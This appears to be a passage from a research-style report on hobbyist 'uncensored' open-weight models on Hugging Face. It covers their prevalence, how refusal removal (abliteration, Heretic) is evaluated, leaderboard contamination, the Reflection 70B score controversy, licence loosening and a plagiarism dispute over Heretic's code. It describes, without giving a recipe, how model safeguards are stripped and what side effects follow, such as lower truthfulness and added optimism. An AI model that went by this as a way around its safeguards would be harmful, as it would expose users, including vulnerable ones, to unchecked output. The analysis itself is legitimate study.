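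The claim that quantised copies attract few downloads compared with full-size models needs better evidence. Sokhansanj reports that quantised models make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would suggest that people mostly prefer the full-size originals. But he also reports 2.76 million downloads for all GGUF models and more than 9.2 million for mradermacher, who specialises in quantised copies, and these figures are hard to reconcile. He also identified quantised models by their names and tags, without opening the files.

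Downloads still allow rough comparisons. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories together had only slightly more downloads than one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. This is a good reason to doubt that uncensored models had reached a mass audience by September 2025.

### The shift towards Chinese base models

In early 2024, nearly all the models from which hobbyists removed refusals were Western. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of that year, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Their share reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. These percentages include repackaged copies, so one redistributor working through a backlog could change them noticeably.

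Over the whole period, 57% of the repositories came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. The two largest families were Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each with about 30% of the total. Llama made up 52% of the Western group, and Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese group. Google's Gemma accounted for roughly 10% of the total and the French company Mistral AI's models for roughly 9%.

Sokhansanj's data show the same trend. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. He still found more models in the Llama family (4,386) than in any other. His method may exaggerate Llama's lead, because he identified families partly by their architecture, or internal design, and other developers, including the Chinese company behind the Yi models, have borrowed Llama's.

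The simplest explanation is that hobbyists modify whatever good models are available. 10a Labs favours this view, and individual producers' choices support it. huihui-ai takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two other leading producers take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. If Chinese models were much easier to uncensor, the busiest producers would probably all have moved to them. Sokhansanj adds that Qwen works well in many languages and comes with good instructions for fine-tuning, while Gemma comes in several sizes to suit different hardware. Neither study tested these explanations.

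The timing also matches a wider change on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, passing American developers (15.8%) for the first time. Those shares are much smaller than the ones for uncensored models because the study includes image models and counts downloads of models from unaffiliated users and international groups separately.

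Producers care about a model's size as well as its origin. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data is 8.1 billion. The strongest open-weight models are many times larger, so a count of uncensored models mainly covers ones that suit home hardware.

### Uncensored models within Hugging Face as a whole

Refusal removal is a small part of what people do with open-weight models. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted were about 0.4% of the more than two million on Hugging Face at the time. Their 43.1 million downloads would be about 2% of the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted across the site. The real share is probably lower, because Sokhansanj could not exclude repeat downloads, as Longpre and colleagues did.

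The division between producers and redistributors also exists outside uncensored models. Longpre and colleagues found that three repackagers, including lmstudio-community and mlx-community, together had over 22% of recent downloads. The mlx-community group, which has about 4,000 members and converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest redistributor of uncensored models, with 218 copies.

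Laufer and colleagues provide the broadest picture of how models descend from one another. They collected the records of 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's API, then downloaded the model cards. Uploaders can name the model theirs came from and say whether they fine-tuned it, quantised it, merged it or made an adapter. Laufer and colleagues used these entries to draw family trees that link each parent model to its children. Cebrian (2026) reused the dataset in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, dating it to July 2025 and counting 3.02 million recorded relations in it.

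One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. IBM's model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the tree still continues for five generations. Some lines of descent on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations long. In general, people often build on fine-tuned models but seldom on quantised ones, so a producer's uncensored model can start a new branch, while a redistributor's copies usually have no descendants.

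Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' recorded details, such as their licences, languages and tasks. Related models were more alike than models picked at random, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each maker changed the details at random, the parent should be the closer match, so makers evidently tend to change the same things in the same direction. The comparison covers only recorded details, so two models with the same parent and nearly identical records may still behave very differently.

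The trees are only as complete as those records. If a hobbyist uploads an abliterated model without naming its parent, the model appears to start a new family. Each size of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 also counts as a separate family, because none is recorded as the parent of another. Cebrian found that about 60% of models that handle both images and text had no recorded parent. Many of those were new, but the records don't distinguish them from modified models whose makers left the field blank.

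## How do hobbyists judge a modified model?

Hobbyists judge a modified model mostly by using it. Some also compare its predictions with the original model's, count how often it refuses requests, or run the standard tests that companies quote in their announcements. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another badly.

### Trying the model out

The simplest way to judge a model is to talk to it. In December 2023, a user who ran fantasy role-plays joined a Hugging Face discussion, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. They had tried many models with up to 30 billion weights, and their favourite was a merge with only 7 billion. Hugging Face's staff had just flagged that merge because it had learned from test questions, which made its scores misleading. A staff member conceded that this might not matter for fantasy dialogue, which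 hardly depends on the mathematics and physics in the tests.

Personal trials can pick up qualities that general tests don't measure. But a few conversations are a small sample, and people who know which model they are using may be swayed by their expectations. Results also depend on each person's prompts and settings. When one user complained that a leaderboard's scores for two models contradicted their experience, the leaderboard's maintainer could only suggest that different prompts or settings might explain the mismatch.

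### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of existing text, with lower scores being better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens in the text, the typical (geometric mean) probability is 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens.

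Hobbyists often use perplexity to check how much quantisation has harmed a model. But perplexity is an average over text written by others, so it is a poor guide to the replies a model would write itself. DontPlanToEnd, who runs a leaderboard for uncensored models, raised this doubt in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a discussion from late 2024. Another user replied with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Shrinking the file from 7.4 to 4.3 gigabytes lowered the score only from 65.2 to 64.6, but at 3.5 gigabytes the score fell to 62.9.

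KL divergence compares two models directly. For each possible next token, it takes the original model's probability P and the modified model's probability Q, multiplies P by the natural logarithm of P/Q, and adds up the results. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "yes" and "no". The original gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the modified model gives 80% and 20%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 - 0.069, which is about 0.037.

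| Modified model's "yes" / "no" | KL divergence from 90% / 10% |
|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0 |
| 88% / 12% | 0.002 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.037 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.37 |
| 21% / 79% | 1.10 |

With a real model, the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and the tester averages it over many prompts. DreamFast's *Gemma 4 E4B*, which compares 23 modified versions of one Google model, follows the procedure built into Heretic. That procedure compares only the first token of the replies to 100 harmless prompts. This is quick but misses changes that appear in the second sentence or only on other subjects. Heretic also selects for a good figure on this measure, so a model made with it scores well partly for that reason.

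The figure is also easy to get wrong. DreamFast at first compared some variants with outdated predictions from the original model and got 1.2 for one of them instead of about 0.002. Different prompts or formulas can also change the result, which may be why the figures on ten model cards differed from DreamFast's by factors of about 3 to 89.

### Refusal counts and standard tests

To count refusals, a tester sends a model a list of requests and has software search the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". The method is fast and free, but it only detects wording. Evasive replies and gibberish can pass as compliance, and an apology by a character in a story can be counted as a refusal. DreamFast instead had another AI model judge every reply, and separately counted replies that were empty or ran on until they hit the length limit. This distinguishes a model that complies from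 one that has broken down, though the judge can also make mistakes.

A model's score also depends on which requests are tested. A quarter of the 400 requests in DreamFast's test asked for copyrighted text, and Google's unmodified model complied with all of those. Its overall compliance rate therefore makes its safety training look much weaker than it was on dangerous subjects.

Standard benchmarks test what else a model can do. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as including a given word. The scores depend heavily on how the scoring software reads the answers. One of DreamFast's variants scored 60.4% on GSM8K when it had to present each answer in the required format, but 81.0% when the software took the last number in the reply. The original model scored 87.0% and 88.0% respectively. Most of the apparent loss of mathematical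 ability was therefore a failure to format answers correctly, which would still matter to someone whose program has to read them.

### How merges climbed the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its researchers struggled to reproduce the scores that developers published. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard ran a free testing program from the research group EleutherAI on spare capacity in the company's computing cluster. Anyone could submit a model, so hobbyists got free testing and a public ranking. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, more than 2 million people visited in the ten months before its relaunch in mid-2024.

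By December 2023, merges with 7 billion weights were outscoring models ten times their size. Users in the contamination discussion traced this partly to two popular fine-tuning datasets that contained questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model trained on test questions is "contaminated", and its score no longer shows how it would do on unfamiliar ones. One user followed model cards back to the datasets and listed ten suspects among the top 20. Two were false alarms. A company had trained one of them on a cleaned version of the data, and the other was a fine-tuned version of that model. Hugging Face's staff tested the listed models, reported contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and began hiding flagged models by default.

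Few of the makers had set out to cheat. Merging was so easy that people combined the highest scorers, submitted the result, and then merged the new leaders. Some models had more than eight others in their ancestry. One hobbyist found that a parent of their new merge had been flagged, and asked how to withdraw the merge before it appeared in the rankings.

In early 2024, rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* described how Marcoroni-7B-v3, a model suspected of contamination, had spread. The evidence against it was circumstantial. It scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from, which was itself under suspicion. It then disappeared from Hugging Face without being flagged, but its descendants stayed on the leaderboard, including models by Maxime Labonne, whose tutorial had taught many people to merge. Labonne asked for his own models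 to be flagged and wrote that he was "embarrassed" to have unknowingly spread contamination. He also thought that the tests were poor and that the merges did seem better than uncontaminated models. Another maker, fblgit, called the flagging a witch hunt and wanted Hugging Face to replace GSM8K instead.

Around the same time, MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every model of this size ranked above Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. NeuralBeagle14-7B was one of the models Labonne had wanted flagged.

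Hugging Face later hid all labelled merges by default, whether or not anyone suspected them. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this grouped honest work with flagged and deleted models. gate369 had reached first place several times, but hardly anyone could see it because of the default setting. A maintainer replied that it was almost impossible to trace the ancestry of "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and that after a few rounds of merging, test results often didn't carry over to actual use. One experienced tester thought an ordinary fine-tuned model scoring 66.7 was about as good as merges scoring around 76.

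Several users suspected that each model is slightly contaminated and that the contamination adds up when models are merged, but nobody in the discussion tested this. Selection could produce a similar pattern, because people who always merge the top scorers will keep picking models whose scores are inflated by contamination or luck.

### How the leaderboard ended

The 2024 relaunch replaced all the tests with harder ones. One of them, GPQA, consists of expert-level science questions. Its creators restrict access to the questions, which makes them less likely to end up in training data. Hugging Face also adjusted scores for guessing. In its example, model A gets 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two choices per question, while model B gets 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 against 25. But random guessing would score about 50 on the second test, so neither model has shown real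 ability there. When scores are rescaled so that guessing earns zero, A averages 2 and B averages 5.

After the relaunch, users could vote on which models to test first, and the staff highlighted models they considered useful. Hugging Face had found that the community barely used many of the 7,500 models it had evaluated, including some top-ranked ones made through more than 20 rounds of merging or fine-tuning. Arguments about models' ancestry continued. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that makers were still submitting merges without the label, and the maintainers again asked for specific examples to investigate.

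On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired and recommended several run by other groups. It had evaluated about 11,000 models in two years, according to Fourrier, one of its maintainers. A hobbyist replied angrily that the alternatives mostly ranked big companies' models and left amateurs with nowhere to compare their own. Quazim0t0, who had once reached 112th place, thanked the team and asked whether anyone knew a good way to test models privately.

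### The UGI Leaderboard

One community leaderboard that outlived it is DontPlanToEnd's UGI ("Uncensored General Intelligence") Leaderboard, which scores models on their willingness to answer and their knowledge. DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions private so that nobody can train on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking them. The leaderboard was still being updated in mid-2026, when DontPlanToEnd's profile showed about 1,800 likes for it and new requests for evaluations. But it depends on one person's time. In BigHuggyD's discussion *Is it just me*, DontPlanToEnd denied having abandoned the leaderboard and said that testing hundreds of models was too much work.

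A user called AphidHf examined its statistics in the late-2024 discussion and worked out that each willingness score was based on just 11 questions, because all the scores were multiples of 10/11. Scores of 10 and 9.1 therefore differed by a single answer. AphidHf recommended publishing a Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for proportions. At the usual 95% level, the interval is about 7.4 to 10 for 11 out of 11 and about 6.2 to 9.8 for 10 out of 11, so the two scores are practically indistinguishable.

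DontPlanToEnd doubted that the interval applied, since the models gave nearly the same answers every time. That is a fair reason not to worry about variation between runs, but with only 11 questions the ranking is still uncertain, because a different set could have changed it.

AphidHf also criticised the knowledge score. DontPlanToEnd had chosen its questions partly because larger models did better on them, which risks rewarding models just for being large. DontPlanToEnd accepted that the score needed its own set of questions, and planned to add more questions and automate the testing.

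### Reflection 70B

Hobbyists can also check a claim together. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. He called it the world's top open-source model and published test scores, including 99.2% on GSM8K, that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several tests. The weights were on Hugging Face, so anyone with enough hardware could try to reproduce the results.

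The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that, within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than the unmodified Llama 3.1. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong with the upload and gave selected testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but Artificial Analysis could not tell which model the server was running. Newly uploaded weights again did worse than the private version.

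Users then began to suspect that the hosted version was a different company's model. In gileneo's discussion *Report*, one user listed evidence that it was Anthropic's Claude. For example, it split text into tokens as Claude did, and something appeared to be removing the word "Claude" from its replies. Someone who had run the published weights at home objected that they behaved quite differently. In *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5*, Enigrand pointed out that this supported the accusation, since it suggested that the uploaded and hosted models were different.

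Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation, the data and the testing code about a month later. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports his explanation that a bug had inflated some of the scores. The corrected score on GSM8K was 95.2%, and the score on MATH, a harder mathematics test, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. Chaudhary denied using Claude. A member of r/LocalLLaMA noted that he had had a month to train a model to fit his story. Another searched the data and found many copies of the phrase "as an AI language model", a sign that much of it came from ChatGPT.

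When leafspark asked mradermacher, the busiest redistributor of uncensored models, to quantise the updated version, the team refused. It then deleted its copies of the original and offered to make new ones only if somebody reproduced the results.

Outsiders established within days that the published weights did not perform as advertised, but they could not prove what had been running on the private server because they could not inspect it. Reflection drew far more attention than most modified models do. *reflection cooked*, a commentary from the time, mentions people who thought the model's replies were among the best they had seen and raises the question of how much of that was a placebo effect. If Shumer had published the same model quietly, with modest claims, those first impressions might have been the only evaluation it got.

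### Twenty-three versions of one model

DreamFast's comparison is one of the most detailed evaluations by hobbyists. DreamFast chose 23 popular and recent modified versions of Gemma 4 E4B and used Abliterlitics, an open-source toolkit for examining modified models, to compare every block of their weights with the original's. DreamFast also measured KL divergence, ran standard tests and collected replies to 400 harmful requests. The work took 77 hours of computing on a single gaming graphics card. Nearly half of that time went on runs that DreamFast had to repeat, including one in which 108 of the original model's replies had come back empty without any warning.

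Small edits generally did less damage than broad ones. Google's model has about 719 blocks of weights. The 15 variants that changed no more than about a fifth of them lost at most 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and all scored slightly higher than the original on GSM8K. Of the eight variants that changed over 40% of the blocks, seven lost 2.8 to 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 to 26.5 on GSM8K.

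The size of the changes matters as well as the number of blocks changed. The eighth broad variant changed more than half of the blocks but lost nothing on either test, because its changes were tiny. Another variant changed the same blocks by 7.5 times as much on average and was badly damaged. Several of the broad variants were also fine-tuned for other purposes, such as imitating another model's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals by changing many blocks.

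Some variants were the same model under different names. Two had identical weights, and the maker of one credited the other. A second pair was almost identical, with no acknowledgement. DreamFast counts four groups of duplicates, but the models in the other two groups only had changes in the same places. The identical pair also gives a rough idea of the noise in the tests. Their GSM8K scores differed by almost half a point and their results on the 400 harmful requests differed by three, so differences of that size between other variants mean very little.

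The broad variant with the tiny changes did not do what its name implied. Its listing suggested that it descended from a model with its refusals removed, but it complied with 123 of the 400 requests, the same number as Google's original. Users who tried it only for ordinary conversation might never have noticed.

The variant DreamFast considered the most damaged was also the most popular, with 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next most popular. It had the highest KL divergence, 1.10, and lost 20.9 points on GSM8K and 14.4 on IFEval, though one or two other variants did slightly worse on individual tests. DreamFast attributes the variant's popularity to a story that an AI agent had built it unaided, and to promotion by Pliny the Prompter, a well-known figure among people who try to break AI safeguards. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

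### What a low KL divergence can miss

DreamFast calls KL divergence the most important measurement because it can reveal damage that benchmarks miss. But a model with a low KL divergence can still do much worse on a benchmark. In the comparison, two fine-tuned variants with KL divergences of 0.05 and 0.07, which DreamFast rates "very good", lost 27 and 17 points on GSM8K, while another with a KL divergence of 0.27 gained a point.

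Truthfulness is another example. All 23 variants scored lower than the original on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Even the variant with the lowest KL divergence (0.0012) dropped from 39.7% to 37.0%, and from 52.1% to 47.6% when it had to write its own answers. Any single drop of this size could be chance, but a drop in all 23 is hard to dismiss as chance, even though some variants are near-duplicates. The original research on the refusal direction also found lower truthfulness, while other scores mostly stayed the same. The cause is unclear. Removing refusals may make a model more willing to go along with a popular misconception, or it may disturb something else that the test measures.

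The most careful study of side effects tested decisions unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with abliterated versions of each by the producer huihui-ai. The models were given the role of research director at an investment fund. They received the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. Each model made every decision five times over 18 weeks of data, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. Neither the original models nor the abliterated ones ever refused.

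The abliterated models predicted a rise in share prices more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The general rise in share prices during the period can't explain the gap, because both models in each pair received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The added optimism didn't make the forecasts more skilful, and none of the models beat buying and holding the shares.

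Fafuła registered three predictions in advance, and the results confirmed only the one about optimism. The other findings are more tentative. Both abliterated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, although the same producer had edited both models.

Fafuła did not measure KL divergence, but Heretic's version of it could miss such a shift. The models gave their decisions in a structured format that begins with a curly bracket. Both versions of a model would almost certainly produce that bracket first, so a comparison of first tokens would show almost no difference. Even at the word where the model chooses, a move from 50% to 62% in favour of a rise gives a KL divergence of only 0.03. DreamFast would rate that "very good", and averaging it with a hundred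 unrelated prompts could hide it.

The study covers one producer's edits, one task, one role and one language, Polish, so the optimism may not extend to other decisions. Fafuła also found that a technical fault can easily look like a discovery. An earlier pilot suggested that abliteration removed doubt, but its two models had been quantised with different software, and the main result changed once Fafuła used the full-precision versions. Later, an outdated formatting file in the abliterated Gemma repository garbled the model's instructions. Fafuła threw out that whole run and repeated it, but a hobbyist comparing two downloads would probably have blamed the abliteration.

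### What hobbyists rarely test

Users who suggested improvements to the UGI Leaderboard wanted to know a model's political leanings, whether it invents web addresses, how well it writes and whether it stays in character. One user proposed telling a model to play a conspiracy theorist and asking it why birds migrate. The model would pass if it answered that birds are surveillance drones. This is a sensible test for fiction, but someone who really believes they are under surveillance might be better off with a model that drops the role, and that model would score worse on this test.

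These evaluations almost never cover effects on vulnerable users. In a refusal count, declining to encourage someone's eating disorder is the same kind of failure as declining to write a villain's speech. DreamFast's tests measure whether a model answers, not how the answer might affect the person who asked. They also stop after one reply, but a role-play can continue for months, and a model that handles a distressed person's first message well might handle the hundredth badly.

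This is understandable, since people mostly test models for their own purposes, and few of the comments about role-play that Lee and colleagues studied on r/LocalLLaMA mentioned any risk to the user. Judging replies to someone in crisis also takes expertise that most hobbyists don't have. But testers could make a basic comparison without putting anyone at risk. They could give an original model and its modified version the same scripted conversations with a fictional person in distress, and ask clinicians to compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Testers could also check whether the optimism Fafuła found in stock-market decisions is part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable, which could matter a great deal to someone seeking approval for a dangerous plan.

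## What do modifiers disclose, and what do they keep back?

People who remove a model's refusals usually advertise this in the model's name so that users looking for an uncensored model can find it. They are less consistent about disclosing which models they started from, what licence applies and how they did the work. Some write long warnings about risk, while others write nothing about it. Most of this information is on the model card, which they write themselves and nobody checks before publication.

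### Missing parents

Hugging Face lets producers record a model's parent in a block of labels at the top of its card, but doesn't require it. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined more than 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card at all. They used the language model Llama 3 to read the remaining cards, and about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Even an informative card often named only the company model at the root of the family tree, not the one its maker had modified. After checking 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the immediate parent, which amounts to at most about a fifth of all the models.

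A year later, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, only a slight improvement. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Models with a recorded parent or child almost always had a card, partly because the label that records a parent is stored in the card. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the children's cards contained wording that marks automatically generated text.

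The parent model listed for a modification can also be misleading. The card for HauhauCS's *Qwen3.6-27B-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive* also appears in a repository under another account, CMagne. HauhauCS is still credited in the text, but the parent label lists only Alibaba's original Qwen model. A family tree drawn from these labels would show CMagne's copy as a separate modification of Qwen.

Merges are harder to trace because a maker may use models that nobody else has. On a 2026 model card for an unfinished merge, DavidAU thanked a collaborator by name and said the merge used several of DavidAU's own fine-tuned models, some of them unreleased, as well as other people's. DavidAU promised full details with the final release. Until a maker lists the source models, other people can't repeat the merge or check those models for contamination.

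The weights can reveal some of what a card leaves out. Fine-tuning moves weights only a little, so the distance between two models' weights indicates how closely the models are related. In a family of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that this distance rose almost exactly in step with the number of links between two models in the family tree. To tell parent from child, they used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. Kurtosis tended to fall during fine-tuning, so the parent is probably the model with higher kurtosis.

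In a small test on image-recognition models, Horwitz and colleagues also matched the descendants of three merges to the right parents every time, though there were only three candidates. The direction test relies on how weights change during training, so it might not work on an abliterated model, whose maker edits the weights directly.

Hobbyists also inspect weights to work out how a model was modified. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison of 12 modified versions of a Google model, used the Abliterlitics toolkit to confirm from one variant's weights that it came from an ordinary run of Heretic. The makers of two other variants had published their changes both as adapters and merged into full models. Rounding had erased most of the changes in the full models, because the file format keeps only two or three significant digits. A maker can therefore describe the method honestly and still publish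 a model that doesn't match the description.

A hobbyist who lists every parent model may still not know what data those models were trained on, because that depends on what the companies upstream disclose. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### How licences loosen

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The licence changed in about 15% of pairs, and 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence required anyone who passed on a modified version to include the agreement, and prohibited sexually explicit uses such as chatbots. When the child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions.

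Google's terms still apply when a hobbyist chooses a different license label, so a role-play company that trusted the label could break conditions it had never seen. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce many of the same license changes, and readers can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is right.

Licence restrictions can also disappear when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the developers dropped restrictive conditions by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

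Big organisations often leave out licence documents too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 items that major organisations had published on Hugging Face under permissive licences. These licences generally require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and copyright notice. Only seven items included both, and none of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. Leaving out the text makes the terms harder for others to follow, though a company doesn't breach its own licence by doing so.

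### Miqu and leaked weights

Modifiers sometimes have no licence to pass on. In late January 2024, an account called miqudev uploaded Miqu, a language model with 70 billion weights, in quantised form only. Users suspected from its answers that it came from the French company Mistral AI. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. He suggested in a comment on the repository that the uploader might consider attribution, but did not publicly demand the model's removal.

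Hobbyists took this as tolerance, if not permission. They converted the files back into a format they could modify, merged Miqu with other models and made the steering vectors mentioned earlier. sophosympatheia, who made a popular role-play merge called Midnight Miqu, warned on its card that the model descended from leaked weights, was suitable only for personal use and carried a legal risk for anyone who downloaded it. The card was unusually frank about the model's ancestry, even though sophosympatheia had no clear right to distribute the model.

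### Public recipes and private methods

The most popular tools make it easy to disclose a method. Heretic writes a model card introduction that names the original model and the version of Heretic, lists the settings of the edit, and gives the refusal count and KL divergence. A producer has to take an extra step to hide these details. The introduction also makes the models easier to count. According to the copy of Weidmann's README kept by Ecosyste.ms, people have published well over 3,000 models made with Heretic.

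An automatic record covers only the step that produced it. If the maker then fine-tunes the model on ordinary chat data before releasing it, some refusals may return, but the card will still show the refusal count from before the fine-tuning.

Other producers prefer to keep their methods private. Some compete for downloads and donations, and a secret method is harder to copy. It is also harder to check, which became the subject of a bitter argument in 2026.

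### The dispute over Heretic's code

HauhauCS is one of the most popular producers of uncensored models. In April 2026, 22 models from the account together had more than 5 million downloads a month, according to *reaper-abliteration analysis*, an accusation published on DreamFast's website. On the card for *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive*, HauhauCS claimed "0/465 Refusals" and "No changes to datasets or capabilities". The card names the original Qwen model but gives no method or benchmark scores.

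People had been asking for both since about January. ArliAI, another participant in the field, objected on Reddit that nobody could compare the models without knowing how HauhauCS had tested them. HauhauCS replied that their models' KL divergence was roughly 10% of what Heretic would produce. In March, when a user on Hugging Face asked about the methods, HauhauCS called them "my own private methods and tools". In April, another user wrote, "Please show something to prove the 'lossless' part", and got no answer. These exchanges all come from the accusers' timeline.

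The accusers then found reaper-abliteration, a program briefly published under a name linked to HauhauCS on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python software. The package and its GitHub repository had disappeared, but the accusers recovered six of its eight known releases from PyPI's file servers. They concluded that it was a copy of Heretic, probably disguised with the help of a language model.

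Their evidence for copying is strong. The package kept the names of all seven of Heretic's code files and 31 of its functions. It also contained 30 of the 32 phrases that Heretic uses to detect refusals, including odd word fragments. According to a comment in the code, one list had been arranged so that it "does not duplicate line-for-line with any fork".

Weidmann examined the files and wrote that he could "say with certainty that this package was plagiarized from Heretic", pointing to design choices he had never seen elsewhere. His statement isn't the independent verification the accusers call it, because the work allegedly copied was his own. But he was well placed to recognise it, and readers can compare the code themselves.

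Heretic's licence, the AGPL, made this a legal question as well as one of etiquette. It lets anyone copy and change the program, but people who distribute a changed version must keep the copyright notices, state that they have modified it and release it under the same licence. The accusers say the package met none of these conditions and carried a licence that prohibited commercial use, though this is their own reading of the law rather than a court's. They also acknowledge that the AGPL covers the program and not the models people make with it. Somebody who altered Heretic and used it only at home would have no duty to share the code, so the alleged breach came from publishing the package.

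Other parts of the case are weaker. HauhauCS never publicly named the tool behind the models, and the accusers say they assumed it was this one. Its first known release dates from 8 February 2026, so it can't directly show how HauhauCS made the models discussed in January. The accusers also estimate that about 60% of the package is Heretic's core, but this can't refer to the amount of code, because by their own line counts Heretic had about 2,750 lines and the package nearly 8,000.

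The accusers have separate evidence from the weights of one model, Qwen3-4B. In a typical block of weights, HauhauCS's edit pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit in an already published Heretic model, with an angle of about 15 degrees between them. When the accusers ran Heretic afresh, the closest match to HauhauCS's edit was about 30 degrees away. This suggests that HauhauCS reused much of the published model's edit, which is a different allegation from copying the program.

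The accusers also tested the claims about quality on five models. HauhauCS's versions had a lower KL divergence than Heretic's on three of them, but the lowest was 52% of Heretic's, not 10%. On the other two, it was about four times Heretic's. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, were 2 to 8 points below the original models'. A Japanese tester, shinao39, had already reported clear losses on one of these models in March. The claim of no refusals held up better, since the accusers found none in three of the five models.

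HauhauCS does not appear to have replied publicly to the accusation of copying. The only account of why the package disappeared comes from the accusers, who describe its disappearance as an attempt to hide the evidence.

On 5 May 2026, Heretic 1.3 introduced reproducible runs. According to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026), Heretic can now store a record of the software versions, graphics card and driver alongside a published model, so that someone with a matching setup can rebuild an identical file and check the maker's figures. In his announcement, Weidmann mentioned an unnamed competitor caught using a plagiarised copy. The dispute may have increased interest in the feature, but it could have been planned anyway, since a contributor had spent weeks writing it and it had received more than 250 review comments.

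AutoKaam says every published model carries such a record, but explains in the same article that producers choose whether to include it. Some do, such as avi686, who tells users of *Qwen3-14B-heretic* that the model is reproducible and where to find the record. These records also matter for moderation, because if a platform deletes a model but somebody has kept its small record, anyone with the original weights and suitable hardware can make the model again.

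### What the accusers didn't ask about

The complaints against HauhauCS concerned credit, licensing and honest testing. None of the headings in *reaper-abliteration analysis* mentions misuse. The accusers even list it as a failure that one small model, asked for bullying material, responded with anti-bullying education. Politicians and researchers, meanwhile, were concerned with how easily people could remove refusals. At the end of May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that US lawmakers were starting to take notice.

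Everyone in the dispute already accepted refusal removal, so they had little reason to argue about it. Credit is also easier to enforce. Weidmann could recognise his own code and complain, whereas a person harmed with the help of a modified model would probably never learn which model it was or who made it.

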